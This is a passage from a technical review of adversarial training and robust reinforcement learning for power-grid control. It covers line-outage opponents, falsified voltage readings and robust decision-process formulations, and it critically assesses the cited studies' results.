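The scores also leave it unclear whether training against an opponent made the difference. All three NeurIPS agents beat zenghsh3 by 6 to 16 points even without an opponent, so they may just be better agents. And lujixiang, which was built for the competition with the opponent, lost 29 points when the opponent was present, closer to zenghsh3's loss than to rl_agnet's. Isolating the effect of the training method would require training the same agent, with the same algorithm and action set, once with an opponent and once without.

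### The N-1 reward

An agent can survive an outage by leaving enough spare capacity beforehand that no other line overloads, or by rerouting power quickly afterwards. The competition score does not measure these separately, so Omnes and colleagues devised the N-1 reward, which measures only preparation.

At every time step, the evaluation simulates the loss of each of the ten lines in turn, starting from the grid as the agent has left it. A line scores 1 if its loss causes no overload anywhere and 0 if it does. The agent gets no chance to respond. The evaluation then sorts the ten scores from worst to best and adds them up with falling weights:

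$$R_t=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,S_{(j),t}\qquad w_j=\exp\!\left(-\lambda\,\frac{j-1}{n-1}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of lines, $S_{(1),t}$ is the worst score at time $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the worst cases dominate. Omnes and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that the worst fifth of the lines gets 95% of the weight. For ten lines, this gives a $\lambda$ of about 13.5 and weights of 1, 0.22, 0.05 and so on. A grid that can lose any one of the ten lines without an overload gets the maximum reward of about 1.29. If losing one particular line would cause an overload, the reward drops to 22% of that maximum, and with two such lines it drops to 5%. A plain count would give these two grids 90% and 80%, and a pure worst-case measure would give both zero. The N-1 reward is therefore close to a worst-case measure, but it still distinguishes a grid with one such line from a grid with three.

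The agents ran through 24 week-long scenarios with no opponent. As in the competition, rl_agnet performed best, and it led in almost every scenario. For each of the ten lines, a disconnection was less likely to cause an overload under rl_agnet than under reco_powerline.

The other NeurIPS agents were disappointing. Except on some nights, binbinchen prepared the grid for outages no better than reco_powerline did, although it had scored 52.4 against the opponent and reco_powerline only 10.8. Omnes and colleagues suspect that such agents mostly repair the damage afterwards. That seems plausible, since an agent that repairs well has little reason to prepare when the opponent strikes once a day and the competition rewards survival either way. During some periods of high demand, no agent, including rl_agnet, could keep the grid ready for an outage for long.

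Relying on repair is risky because an overloaded line stays connected for only two steps, and the agent can change little in each. The agent may have enough time to relieve one overloaded line, but it may not have enough to relieve three at once. Pan and colleagues set out to find outages that overload several lines at once.

### Training against a learned attacker

Pan and colleagues trained their attacker with reinforcement learning on a decision process they call the adversary MDP. As in the method Zhang and colleagues used to train an adversary that feeds an agent false readings, the agent is fixed and its reward is reversed for the attacker, but this attacker chooses lines to disconnect. In one of their examples, the attacker cut a line whose loss overloaded three others, while a randomly chosen outage typically overloaded none.

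The winner of the NeurIPS competition, an agent built to face the competition opponent, kept the grid running for all 864 steps of every test scenario when there were no attacks. It survived 155 steps on average against an attacker that, much like the competition opponent, picked lines at random in proportion to their load, and 7 steps against the learned attacker. Both attackers could strike every 50 steps, nearly six times as often as in the competition, which accounts for some of the drop in survival. Because they shared this limit, the difference between 155 and 7 comes from which lines the learned attacker chose and when it struck.

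For the defense, the natural goal is an agent that does as well as possible against the attacker that hurts it most:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\theta'}\;J(\theta,\theta')$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the agent's parameters, $\theta'$ is the attacker's, and $J$ is the agent's expected total reward. Pan and colleagues trained one attacker, froze it, and then trained the agent against that attacker only, maximizing $J(\theta,\theta')$ over $\theta$ with $\theta'$ fixed. They did not use the more direct approach of training the two in alternation, as ATLA does, because earlier experiments outside power systems suggested that alternation converges slowly and does not make agents more robust. At each step the attacker moves first, and the agent sees the resulting outage before it acts.

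Training under attack was also difficult when the agent's parameters started out random, so Pan and colleagues first trained it for 100 epochs (rounds of training) on an unattacked grid, then for another 100 with the attacker present. Probably, as with the simulated robots that kept falling over, an agent whose grid blacks out at the first attack never sees the states it could learn from.

Pan and colleagues used the agent that won the WCCI competition, built by a team from the Korean university KAIST, on a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines. They trained it against three kinds of opponent and tested each version against three kinds of attacker. The tests covered ten scenarios of up to 864 steps, with the same limit of one attack every 50 steps. They trained three copies of each version, ran each copy three times and kept its lowest score. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets,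 the average number of steps before a blackout. Rewards are on the normalized L2RPN scale, where 0 is the score for doing nothing on an unattacked grid.

| Opponent in training | Tested on random outages | Tested on load-weighted outages | Tested on the learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −72.1 (65) | −72.9 (44) | −76.5 (46) |
| Random outages | −60.2 (102) | −51.4 (141) | −85.7 (24) |
| Load-weighted outages | −69.3 (91) | −54.9 (108) | −82.8 (39) |
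| Learned attacker | −24.1 (308) | −16.3 (419) | −39.0 (333) |

This comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of the training method than the competition scores do, because all four versions start from the same agent and use the same algorithm and actions. Under the learned attacker, the undefended agent lasted 46 steps (less than four hours) and probably blacked out at the first strike. The agent trained against that attacker lasted 333 steps (about 28 hours), so it withstood roughly six strikes. It also did slightly better than the undefended agent without an attack.

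With the defended agent, the grid still blacked out on average less than halfway through the scenario, and the agent's reward of −39.0 was well below what doing nothing earns without attacks. The attacker also did not adapt after the agent had learned to resist it. The experiment is convincing evidence that outage training has an effect, but a real operator could not accept a grid that fails after 28 hours of attack.

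### Why the stronger opponent taught more

In the table, agents trained against random outages lasted 24 steps under the learned attacker, compared with 46 for the undefended agent. With three copies of each, the difference is too small to show that this training made agents worse, but it clearly did not help. The agent trained against the learned attacker also did best against random and load-weighted outages, beating the agents trained on those attacks.

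Part of the explanation is that opponents differ in how often their strikes teach the agent anything. Roughly ten of the 59 lines were open to attack. Suppose that losing one of them would start a cascade, and that the grid can absorb the loss of any one of the others. A scenario of 864 steps has room for about 17 strikes. An opponent that picks lines at random hits the critical line fewer than two times on average, and its other strikes mostly show the agent that it can carry on as before. A learned opponent can hit the critical line repeatedly, so nearly every strike trains the agent to reroute power around its loss.

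The agent also learns different things from the two opponents. Rerouting that works when the critical line is out has to leave spare capacity on the remaining paths, and that capacity also helps when a less important line fails. An agent that has practiced only on minor outages may instead respond by sending more power over the critical line, since that line has almost always been available. Such an agent handles random outages better but becomes no safer against an attacker who knows which line is critical.

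For this to work, the attacker must have learned which lines are critical to the grid, not just the quirks of one agent. Pan and colleagues checked this by testing an attacker trained on the KAIST agent against other agents. It cut the average survival of the third-placed WCCI agent from 451 steps to 98, and that of a simple DQN agent from 128 to 27. An attacker trained on the weak DQN agent cut the KAIST agent's survival from 790 steps to 444, whereas the attacker trained on the KAIST agent itself cut it to 18. An attacker evidently must train on a capable agent to learn which lines matter, because a weak agent blacks out whatever the attacker does.

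### When the opponent is too strong

Experiments that van der Sar and colleagues ran for their survey suggest that the harshest possible opponent is not the best one to train against. They trained PPO agents on a 14-substation grid with and without a line-cutting opponent, using five random seeds for each, and then tested both groups under attack. The agents trained with the opponent survived 5.7% of a scenario, compared with 4.7% for the others. Each scenario lasts 8,064 steps, or four weeks, so the gain is about seven hours. No agent completed a scenario.

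Even that small gain may not be due to the opponent, because the two kinds of agent also had different training settings. For example, only the agents trained with the opponent received a bonus for trying varied actions. Those agents did much worse than the others on the unattacked grid, and their training curves hardly rose. Training five times as long made little difference.

Other design choices mattered more. When van der Sar and colleagues cut the agent's list of possible actions from 133 to nine that experts chose for robustness, survival under attack rose to 6.9% with opponent training and to 5.4% without it. Combining the best settings from all their experiments raised survival to 8.6%. A greedy program that doesn't learn, but simulates every action and takes the one that leaves the lowest peak loading, reached 9.0%. That program had completed every scenario on the same grid without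 attacks.

Van der Sar and colleagues think the opponent may be at fault. Other researchers had found that losing certain lines makes this small grid almost impossible to operate, and the opponent in these experiments could cut those lines. An agent learns nothing from an outage that no action could have survived. Pan and colleagues had avoided this problem by excluding from attack the lines whose loss causes an immediate blackout, and by training the agent on a quiet grid first. The range of useful opponents therefore seems fairly narrow, because their attacks must do serious damage but still leave the agent some response that works.

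On an easy grid, training against an opponent can help even an agent that will never face one. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) trained agents on a five-substation grid, with five runs for each design. They measured how many training steps an agent needed before it could complete a given scenario and never fail it again. Their best design needed about 0.1 million steps with an opponent and, in most scenarios, about 1.5 million without one.

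The average of 1.5 million steps is somewhat misleading, because the spread across runs is larger than the average. The figures fit four of the five runs learning within about half a million steps and the fifth never becoming reliable within the six million allowed. If so, the opponent's main benefit was to prevent that occasional failure, probably by showing the agent a wider variety of situations than the fixed generation and demand data contain. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues made this comparison on a grid without attacks, so it is evidence about how reliably agents learn but only weak evidence about how they cope with outages.

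### Newer designs tested with an opponent

Several recent studies report high survival rates with an opponent present, but they vary the agent's design and not the opponent it trains against. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) gives an agent two policies. A "general" policy runs the grid while all lines are comfortably within their limits, and a "critical" policy takes over when any line's loading passes a threshold. This is sensible because calm periods and emergencies call for very different behavior, and a single network may learn the rare emergencies poorly.

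The tests used a 14-substation grid with demand raised by 25%. Each test began with the loss of one to five lines, after which an opponent could attack at every step. On the survival measure, the agent scored between 95 and 99, while a grid with no agent scored 70 after losing one line at the start and below 1 after losing five.

These numbers are hard to interpret. Peter and Korkali compared their agent only with no agent, so it is unclear whether the second policy helped or whether any competent agent would have done as well. The agent also scored slightly higher after five initial failures than after one, when one would expect the opposite on a real grid. Finally, the formula for the opponent, taken literally, disconnects every line whenever no line is heavily loaded. No agent could survive that, so the opponent in the simulations must have followed a different rule.

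*A cascading policy learning framework for enhancing power grid resilience* describes an agent trained in three stages on the same 36-substation grid that Pan and colleagues used. A single network trains first with PPO, then with a more cautious algorithm called trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and finally with advantage actor-critic (A2C). Each later stage starts from the previous stage's weights. The opponent attacks on the competition's schedule. The reward also penalizes high loading after the simulated loss of each line in turn, so the agent learns to prepare for outages as well as repair them.

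The staged agent survived at least 24 hours in 84 of 100 attacked scenarios, while agents trained with a single algorithm did so in 0, 2 and 34. However, 24 hours is exactly one attack period, so an agent could last that long by handling a single outage. On average, the staged agent lasted 861 steps, or about three days.

There are also reasons to doubt the ranking of the designs. The researchers trained each configuration only once, and two reinforcement-learning runs of the same design can perform very differently. The order PPO, A2C, TRPO has a success rate of 62% in one place and 42% in another. Two other orders have identical averages, spreads and medians, which separately trained agents would almost never produce. The researchers trained no version without the opponent, so the experiment can't show whether outage training itself helps.

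In 10 of the 16 scenarios that the staged agent lost, the opponent cut an important line just before planned maintenance took out a parallel one. The agent then had to handle two missing lines at once, which is more than the N-1 principle requires. An attacker who can read the maintenance schedule could time an outage to cause this.

*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) tested another way to divide the work, in which regional agents propose actions and a central agent chooses among them. With an opponent on a 14-bus grid, the version with greedy regional agents consistently did better than a single agent. But that version simulates the whole list of actions, and training took so much computation that only two of ten runs finished.

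### Preparing for outages by simulation

Some of the most successful competitors simulated the outages, which Omnes and colleagues had hoped to avoid, but mostly during training, when time matters less. Van der Sar and colleagues describe an agent from 2023 that extends binbinchen, the runner-up in the NeurIPS competition. Binbinchen learned by imitating a "teacher" program that picks whichever action best relieves the grid in its current state. The newer agent's teacher also simulates each action together with the loss of each line from a chosen set, and prefers actions that leave the grid able to withstand such a loss. The agent's score against the competition opponent rose from 46.9 to 49.1, though some of that increase may come from other changes, such as a rule that returns the grid to its standard layout in quiet periods.

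The winner of the 2023 competition combined three such teachers, one for ordinary overloads, one for lines that an attacker has just cut, and one for attacks that might come next. This approach has an advantage over training against a live opponent because the teacher can examine every line on the list, while the agent would have to wait for the opponent to choose each one.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a controller that relies on optimization and short simulations and uses almost no learning. The paper reports that it completed 189 of 208 test scenarios in that year's AI4RealNet challenge, which included attacks on lines. Six of the controller's components each increased the number of completed scenarios, including one that looks ahead to scheduled outages. The learned components tested had no statistically detectable benefit.

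Learning could still be useful despite this result, because a neural network responds in milliseconds, while simulation takes longer as grids grow. But outage-trained agents now have to be measured against a controller that plans ahead, since beating an undefended agent is much easier. The optimization-based controller succeeded partly by keeping certain lines out of service in advance, which worked because the challenge's attacks followed a fixed protocol. An attacker free to choose a different line could exploit the lost redundancy.

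## Does training on falsified voltage readings prevent voltage violations?

Training on falsified readings has prevented voltage violations in simulation, at least against the kinds of attack the agent saw in training. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, counted 5,437 violations when they attacked an ordinary agent and none when they used the same attack on an agent that had trained on such attacks. Other recent studies of voltage and frequency control also found benefits, but these were smaller or harder to quantify. One of them suggests that limiting how far a controller may move its devices in one step helps more than the training does.

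### The feeder and its controller

Chung and Zhang simulated the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard test network, in the PowerGym environment. They added 20 solar installations, each with an inverter that can supply or absorb reactive power. Every hour for 24 hours, the agent sets these inverters along with the feeder's voltage regulators, capacitor banks and batteries. It reads the voltage at every bus, the charge in each battery and the settings it chose an hour earlier. The reward has the same form as PowerGym's. Of the 15 daily demand profiles, they used ten for training, two for evaluation during development and three for the final test. For each simulated day, they scaled the demand by a random factor between 80% and 120%.

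The agent is a double deep Q-network (DQN). An ordinary DQN uses the same network to choose the next action and to score it, which tends to make the scores too high, so the double version chooses with one network and scores with a slower-changing copy. Because the method needs a discrete set of actions, Chung and Zhang let each inverter take only 21 positions. The 20 inverters alone then have $21^{20}$ joint settings, or about $3\times10^{26}$. No network can have an output for each of these, so theirs must score the devices separately, but they do not describe how.

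### How the false readings enter the training

After each simulated hour, an ordinary Q-network moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ for the state $s$ and action $a$ toward the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. Chung and Zhang replace $s'$ in some of these updates with a falsified version, $\hat s'$.

To build $\hat s'$, the program first finds the action that the network currently rates lowest. It then searches for voltage readings that would push the agent toward that action, using a PGD attack that starts at a random point, takes 20 steps of 0.0125 and can change each reading by at most 0.1 in either direction. The steps add up to 0.25, which is enough to cross the whole allowed range of 0.2. The attacker can alter only the voltages, so battery charge and device settings stay accurate.

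Falsification starts at episode 1,000 of 9,000 and happens with probability 0.5, so about 4,000 episodes' worth of training involves false readings. The rest keeps the agent in practice on accurate readings, which it will see on most days.

Chung and Zhang start the attacks late because strong attacks made training unstable when they came too early, and because the agent could overfit to them. Early attacks cause problems partly because PGD follows the gradient of the agent's own network, and a network with random initial weights can't reliably identify the worst action. An attack on such a network amounts to large random errors, which teach the agent nothing about its real weaknesses. A Q-network also learns partly from its own estimates of the next state's value. If attacks corrupt those estimates before they are accurate, the errors feed into later estimates.

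The agent is still fairly undertrained when the attacks begin, though. Its exploration rate, the share of actions it picks at random, starts at 1 and is repeatedly multiplied by 0.9995. If this happens once per episode, which would bring the rate to its floor of 0.01 near the end of training, the agent still picks about 60% of its actions at random at episode 1,000. So the attack-free episodes probably give it a rough idea of the feeder rather than a finished policy. Pan and colleagues similarly trained their agent on a grid without outages before introducing the attacker.

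### Fifty simulated days

Chung and Zhang trained three agents: one without attacks, one on single-step FGSM attacks and one on PGD attacks. They tested each for 50 simulated days, or 1,200 hourly steps. The table shows the total violations, the average daily reward (closer to zero is better) and, for the defended agents, how many device settings changed per step.

| Agent trained on | Attack in the test | Violations | Reward | Switches per step |
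|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | None | 650 | −7.11 | |
| No attacks | FGSM | 3,000 | −23.34 | |
| No attacks | PGD | 5,437 | −19.96 | |
| FGSM | FGSM | 0 | −9.43 | 7.58 |
| FGSM | PGD | 257 | −10.35 | 7.18 |
| PGD | FGSM | 0 | −9.16 | 8.69 |
| PGD | PGD | 0 | −8.49 | 6.24 |

The undefended agent averaged 13 violations a day without an attack, 60 under FGSM and 109 under PGD. Training on PGD removed all violations under both attacks. Training on FGSM, which takes less computation, cut violations under PGD by 95%, leaving 257 in total. These probably remained because FGSM shifts nearly every reading by the full 0.1, so the agent wasn't trained on the intermediate readings that PGD often produces.

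The improvement is large partly because the undefended agent was weak to begin with. The PGD-trained agent had fewer violations under attack than the undefended agent had without one, and it earned slightly more reward when neither was attacked, so its training must have improved more than its resistance to attack. Chung and Zhang suggest that the false readings made the agent explore a wider range of situations, and their training curves show the undefended agent learning more slowly and ending lowest. Longer or better-tuned training without attacks might have removed many of the 650 violations, and perhaps some of the 5,437.

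Finding no violations in 1,200 hours also does not rule out a low violation rate. Even if those hours were independent, a true rate of one hour with a violation in every 400 would be within the usual 95% confidence limit, and they are not independent because they come from three demand profiles. The test attacks also used the same settings as the training attacks. Chung and Zhang did not train a new adversary against their agent, although learned adversaries had done more damage to simulated robots than gradient attacks had.

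The PGD-trained agent switched more when resisting the unfamiliar FGSM attack. It changed 8.69 settings per step, compared with 6.24 under PGD, or about 59 more changes a day. Chung and Zhang take this as a sign that the agent was actively compensating for the attack. They contrast it with the FGSM-trained agent, which switched slightly less under the unfamiliar PGD attack and did not keep voltages within limits. Whether the extra changes matter to a utility depends on which devices made them, because a regulator changes taps mechanically and wears out, while an inverter adjusts its output electronically. The published totals combine the two. They also cover only the defended agents under attack, so they don't show whether the defense itself increases switching.

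### Why FGSM cost more reward and PGD caused more violations

The undefended agent lost more reward under FGSM than under PGD, although PGD caused almost twice as many violations. Chung and Zhang attribute this to how the two attacks use their perturbation budget. FGSM moved 92% of the readings it falsified the maximum allowed distance from their true values, compared with 44% for PGD. PGD's changes were smaller but in more harmful directions, and they lowered the agent's estimate of its action values by 1.88, twice as much as FGSM's did.

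That explains why PGD caused more violations, but not why the reward was lower under FGSM. PowerGym's reward formula may explain this. The penalty for each violation equals its depth in per unit, so a voltage of 0.94 loses 0.01 points. PowerGym expects voltages between 0.8 and 1.2, so the penalty for one violation can hardly exceed 0.15. Even if all 60 daily violations under FGSM had been that deep, they would have lowered the reward by 9 points, but the agent lost about 16. If Chung and Zhang kept PowerGym's formula, the other 7 or more points must have been lost to switching, battery use and power losses.

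Probably, then, FGSM made the agent change device settings wildly from hour to hour, which is expensive but does not always push a voltage out of the band, while PGD steered it toward steadier settings that left many buses slightly outside the band. The difference matters to a utility because an attacker who wants to wear out equipment would choose a different attack from one who wants to damage customers' appliances. A defense tuned to protect the total reward could overlook the attack on appliances.

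### What does the agent learn from a false next state?

Chung and Zhang describe their problem in the terms of an SA-MDP, but their learning target departs from that model by one symbol. Let $Q$ be the network that picks the action and $Q^-$ the slower copy that scores it. The two targets are

$$y_{\text{SA-MDP}}=r+\gamma\,Q^-\big(s',\,\arg\max_{a'}Q(\hat s',a')\big)$$

$$y_{\text{Chung–Zhang}}=r+\gamma\,Q^-\big(\hat s',\,\arg\max_{a'}Q(\hat s',a')\big)$$

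Both pick the next action from the false reading. The first then scores that action at the true state, and the second scores it at the false one.

Suppose the true voltage at the next step is 0.93 and the attacker reports 1.00. The agent sees a healthy bus and leaves it alone. The SA-MDP target scores that choice at the true voltage, where it causes a violation, so the agent learns that the situation is dangerous. Chung and Zhang's target scores it at the reported voltage, where it is sensible, so the update doesn't reflect the harm.

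How much this matters depends on what the agent sees when it makes its next decision, which the printed algorithm doesn't specify. If the agent sees the false reading of 1.00, it leaves the bus alone, the true voltage stays low, and the poor reward goes into memory with that reading. The harm then reaches the agent one step later, through the reward. The network learns the value of a reading when some readings are false, which is reasonable.

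Taken literally, however, the algorithm chooses each action from the current state $s$ and falsifies only the next state, so the agent never acts on a false reading during training. The target corresponds to an attacker who really moves the voltages, which resembles a robust MDP more than an SA-MDP. An agent that prepares for sudden voltage shifts has a reason to keep every bus near the middle of the band. This margin would also protect it against many false readings, but it would not learn how to act when a reading is ambiguous.

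Either of these two versions could produce zero violations on a feeder where it is easy to keep voltages near the middle of the allowed band, so the test results do not distinguish between them. On a feeder where that is harder, the defense could work with one version and fail with the other.

### How large is a budget of 0.1?

Chung and Zhang chose the budget of 0.1 to challenge the agent without producing unrealistic states, but they do not state its unit. PowerGym reports voltages in per unit, so the budget is probably in per unit too. If so, it equals the full width of the permitted band, which runs from 0.95 to 1.05. A true voltage of 0.90, a serious violation, could appear as 1.00, and a true voltage of 1.00 could appear as anything from 0.90 to 1.10. The voltage regulators on this feeder can shift the voltage by at most 0.1 in either direction, in 16 steps, so the attacker could misreport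 a voltage by as much as a regulator can correct it.

In the earlier example of a single-threshold controller, no rule based on the current reading was safe once the error exceeded 0.04, yet the PGD-trained agent had no violations with a budget of 0.1. This would be less surprising if the network's inputs were rescaled so that the range from 0.8 to 1.2 became 0 to 1, because a budget of 0.1 would then correspond to 0.04 per unit. Otherwise, the agent must either get its voltage information from something other than the current readings or hardly need it.

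The agent has some reliable information, because the attacker can't alter the battery charge or the previous device settings. It could also have learned settings that keep the voltages in the band almost regardless of the readings. Fan and colleagues ranked the 123-bus feeder as the least prone to violations at ordinary demand among their four test feeders. But the agent did not ignore the readings completely, since it switched devices more under one attack than under the other. Chung and Zhang did not include an agent that never moves any device, which would have been a useful comparison.

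An attack with a budget that large would also be easy to notice. According to *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large sensor attacks left a simulated controller with no usable view of the system but were easier for operators to detect than subtle ones. An operator would probably notice if a large share of a feeder's voltages jumped by 0.1 within an hour. Training against such a strong attack may still be worthwhile, because an agent that withstands it should also withstand smaller attacks. But the agent may then plan for attacks that would never get past the control center's checks.

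### When the commands matter more than the training

*Adversarially Robust Reinforcement Learning for Energy Management in Microgrids with Voltage Regulation* (2026), a study from the University of Alberta, includes the comparison that Chung and Zhang left out. It uses a version of the same 123-node feeder, with household solar panels and batteries. The agent reads four totals (active and reactive power, for generation and for demand) instead of voltages, and the attacker adds a random error of up to 0.05 to each total.

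The study compared two ways for the agent to control the battery. In one, the agent sets the power directly, so a single false reading can make it swing from one extreme to the other. In the other, it chooses a change in active and reactive power, and the program clips any change that exceeds the device's limits. The study combined these with several kinds of training. One agent trained on noisy readings, and others trained with an extra penalty based on adversarial counterfactual error, which compares the expected cost if the reading is true with the expected cost averaged over the states that could have produced it. A large gap means that the agent is relying heavily on a reading that may be false.

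Agents that set power levels directly left about 94% of the buses outside the permitted band, with or without the penalty. With incremental commands, ordinary PPO and the noise-trained agent had no buses outside the band at an early checkpoint, and the agent with the penalty had about 8%. Robust training made no visible difference to the voltages, or made them slightly worse. The researchers found that the penalty helped only against a second, stronger attack that used the agent's own value estimates. They conclude that the form of the commands largely determines whether voltages stay in the band, while the penalty makes learning steadier.

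Physics supports the first part of that conclusion. The voltage drop along a line depends mainly on the power flowing through it multiplied by the line's resistance and reactance. A battery that suddenly charges at full power can lower the voltage of everything beyond it, and a hundred batteries reacting to the same false total will lower it together. Small steps limit the damage from any one false reading, and a later accurate reading allows the controller to correct the error.

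A controller that did nothing kept every bus within the voltage band, so the violations in this experiment came from the learned controllers' own commands. Because random errors of this size are a mild attack, the agents that set power outright would probably have failed with accurate readings too. This kind of experiment is good for exposing a harmful controller but less suited to showing that robust training protects customers, because customers on that feeder needed no protection.

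### Attacks coordinated over time and across devices

Chung and Zhang's attacker falsifies each reading without planning for the following hours. An attacker might instead add a small error in the same direction for hours, so that the false voltages look as smooth as real ones. *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Amiri, 2026) presents RADAR, a defense designed for that threat. According to the abstract, RADAR reduces safety violations by over 80% compared with strong baselines on two tasks, keeping a car in its lane and controlling grid voltage.

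In the grid task, the agent sets the voltage targets of six generators on a 14-bus network every five minutes for a day, and the attacker falsifies its voltage readings. The attacker is a second network with a memory (an LSTM). It sees the true state, the agent's last action and its own last falsification, and it trains alongside the agent with two updates for each of the agent's. The agent's reward also includes a penalty for violations:

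$$\tilde r_t=r_t-\lambda\,c_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of buses outside the band. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the expected daily total of $c_t$ exceeds a limit of 50 and falls when it is below. Amiri tested each trained agent against a new attacker trained to target it, which is a harder test than reusing the attack from training.

RADAR's 80% reduction in voltage violations is relative to robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains against the same kind of attacker but has no penalty for violations. Under attack, some bus was outside the voltage band in 5.6% of time steps with RADAR and 28.3% with RARL. Another rival, which has such a penalty and trains against an attacker without memory, had a rate of 6.9%. RADAR's rate was about 19% lower than that, and the two methods' spreads across five training runs overlap.

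Most of the protection seems to come from penalizing voltage violations directly, which is useful whether or not anyone is attacking. Adding the penalty to an agent trained against an attacker with memory cut the violation rate from 28.3% to 5.6%. Giving the attacker memory when the penalty was already in place cut it only from 6.9% to 5.6%.

RADAR still had voltage violations in 5.6% of steps, or about 16 of the 288 steps in a day, and 31% of days counted as unsafe. This fits the training goal, which allows an average of 50 violations a day and does little to push violations lower. A utility would presumably set a stricter limit, but the downsides of doing so on this grid are uncertain.

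The strength of the attack is also unclear. Amiri describes a limit of 0.05 per unit on each voltage reading, but the list of settings gives 0.05 as a limit on the combined size of all the errors (the square root of the sum of their squares). Under the second limit, an attacker who spread the error evenly across 14 buses could move each reading by only about 0.013. The first limit would let the attacker make a bus at the edge of the allowed voltage band appear to be in the middle of it, while the second would be barely noticeable at most buses. Until it is clear which limit was used, the 5.6% cannot be compared with the results of Chung and Zhang.

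An attacker can also coordinate errors across devices. Dai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied distribution networks where several agents each control part of the equipment. One of their attacks falsifies readings so that all the agents err in the same direction. For example, equal errors from 20 inverters add up to 20 times a single error if they all point the same way, but typically only about 4.5 times if they point in random directions, because they partly cancel. Even small falsifications of this kind increased power losses and caused overvoltage, and they did more harm than FGSM or random noise. Dai and colleagues report that a training penalty called gradient leveling effectively reduced the damage.

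### Frequency control

Voltage is local, whereas the frequency of an interconnected grid depends on the balance between generation and consumption across the whole grid. When consumption rises, the generators slow down slightly, and a controller raises their output until the frequency returns to normal. False readings are in one respect more dangerous in frequency control than in voltage control, because the controller may act several times a second, without an hour-long pause in which an operator might notice a mistake.

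Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui (2026), in *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, divided a 39-bus test grid with nine generators into three areas and gave each area its own agent. Each agent reads the frequency deviation, the deviation in power exchanged with neighboring areas and three related signals. All three trained for 1,000 episodes on accurate readings and then for another 100 on false ones. During the second phase, the program shifts each agent's readings $o_i$ by

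$$\delta_i=-\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_{o_i}Q_i}{\|\nabla_{o_i}Q_i\|}$$

where $Q_i$ is the agent's estimate of future reward. This is a single step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the estimate fastest.

The method handles the consequences of a false reading better than Chung and Zhang's target does. The agents act on the false readings, the simulated grid responds, and the program stores the true state that follows, so the value estimates reflect what misinformed actions do to the frequency. However, when the method estimates the value of the next state, it assumes that the agents will read that state accurately. Each update therefore treats the attack as if it were about to end. As printed, the algorithm also adjusts the policy only at accurate readings, so the agents learn how bad a misinformed action can be but get no direct practice in choosing well from a false reading.

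Dini and colleagues first attacked the undefended agents by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to two readings in one area. They kept the noise small because larger errors are more likely to fail the control center's data checks. Frequency control in that area deteriorated badly, and the disturbance spread to the other two areas. The effect outlasted the attack by several seconds because one of the agent's input signals adds up past errors. After the extra training, the agents kept the frequency close to normal even with noise in all three areas at once, and they behaved almost as before without an attack. Dini and colleagues show these results in plots but don't give numbers for the size of the improvement.

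The test was much easier than the training. The agents trained on errors chosen to exploit their weaknesses but were tested on random errors, which tend to cancel out when the controller acts every tenth of a second. Chen and colleagues found that random noise did far less harm to a grid agent than a deliberately chosen attack of the same size. The test also kept the running total and rate of change of the control error accurate, although a real controller would compute both from the falsified readings. An attacker who kept pushing the frequency reading in the same direction would make the running total less accurate with every step, and Dini and colleagues did not test whether the retrained agents could handle this.

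## Do robust decision-process formulations reduce voltage violations?

Robust formulations have reduced voltage violations in simulation, but the clearest reductions are for unintentional errors. Researchers have designed volt-var agents to tolerate an inaccurate grid model, inaccurate forecasts of load and solar output, and deliberately altered measurements. Most of the violation figures come from work on models and forecasts, although an attacker would more likely alter the measurements.

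### Errors in the grid model

Utilities often don't know the exact resistance and reactance of their distribution lines. They calculate both from the type and length of the wire, but the true values also depend on temperature, the shape of the line and manufacturing tolerances. An agent trained in a simulator with the calculated values may learn responses that are slightly wrong for the real feeder. Liu and Wu (2020) tried to prepare an agent for this mismatch in *Two-stage Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-VAR Control*.

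A line with a solar plant at its far end shows why small errors matter. The voltage at the plant is roughly

$$V\approx V_0+rP+xQ$$

where $V_0$ is the voltage at the near end, $r$ and $x$ are the line's resistance and reactance, and $P$ and $Q$ are the active and reactive power that the plant feeds in, all in per unit. Suppose $V_0$ is 1.00 and $rP$ is 0.08 on a sunny day, so the voltage would rise to 1.08. The plant's inverter can lower it by absorbing reactive power, which makes $Q$ negative. Doing so puts more current through the line and wastes power, so an efficient controller absorbs only enough to reach 1.05, at $xQ=-0.03$. If the true resistance is 10% higher than the model's and the true reactance is 10% lower, the same action leaves the voltage at 1.061.

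Liu and Wu let a second learning agent choose such errors. At each step, the main agent sets the reactive power of the inverters and other fast devices, and the adversary picks a deviation in resistance and reactance for every line. The agent tries to maximize the expected total reward and the adversary tries to minimize it, as in Pan and colleagues' setup with a line attacker. The reward falls with power losses and with the square of each bus's voltage violation. This setup is close to a robust MDP, since the uncertainty is in the feeder rather than the readings. The adversary can learn harmful combinations, such as high resistance with low reactance on the lines that serve solar plants, which independent random errors would rarely produce on many lines at once. It is also harsher than reality in one respect, since it can change the lines at every step, whereas real impedances drift slowly.

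Liu and Wu first tried RARL, the method that Amiri later used as a baseline, but it converged poorly on their feeders. RARL trains the agent and the adversary in turn, each with its own estimate of future reward. Because the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, Liu and Wu replaced the separate estimates with a shared one, $Q(s,a,b)$, of the agent's future reward when the agent takes action $a$ and the adversary takes action $b$ in state $s$. The agent adjusts its policy to raise $Q$, and the adversary adjusts its own to lower it. With the shared estimate, the agent learned about as fast as ordinary SAC does without an adversary.

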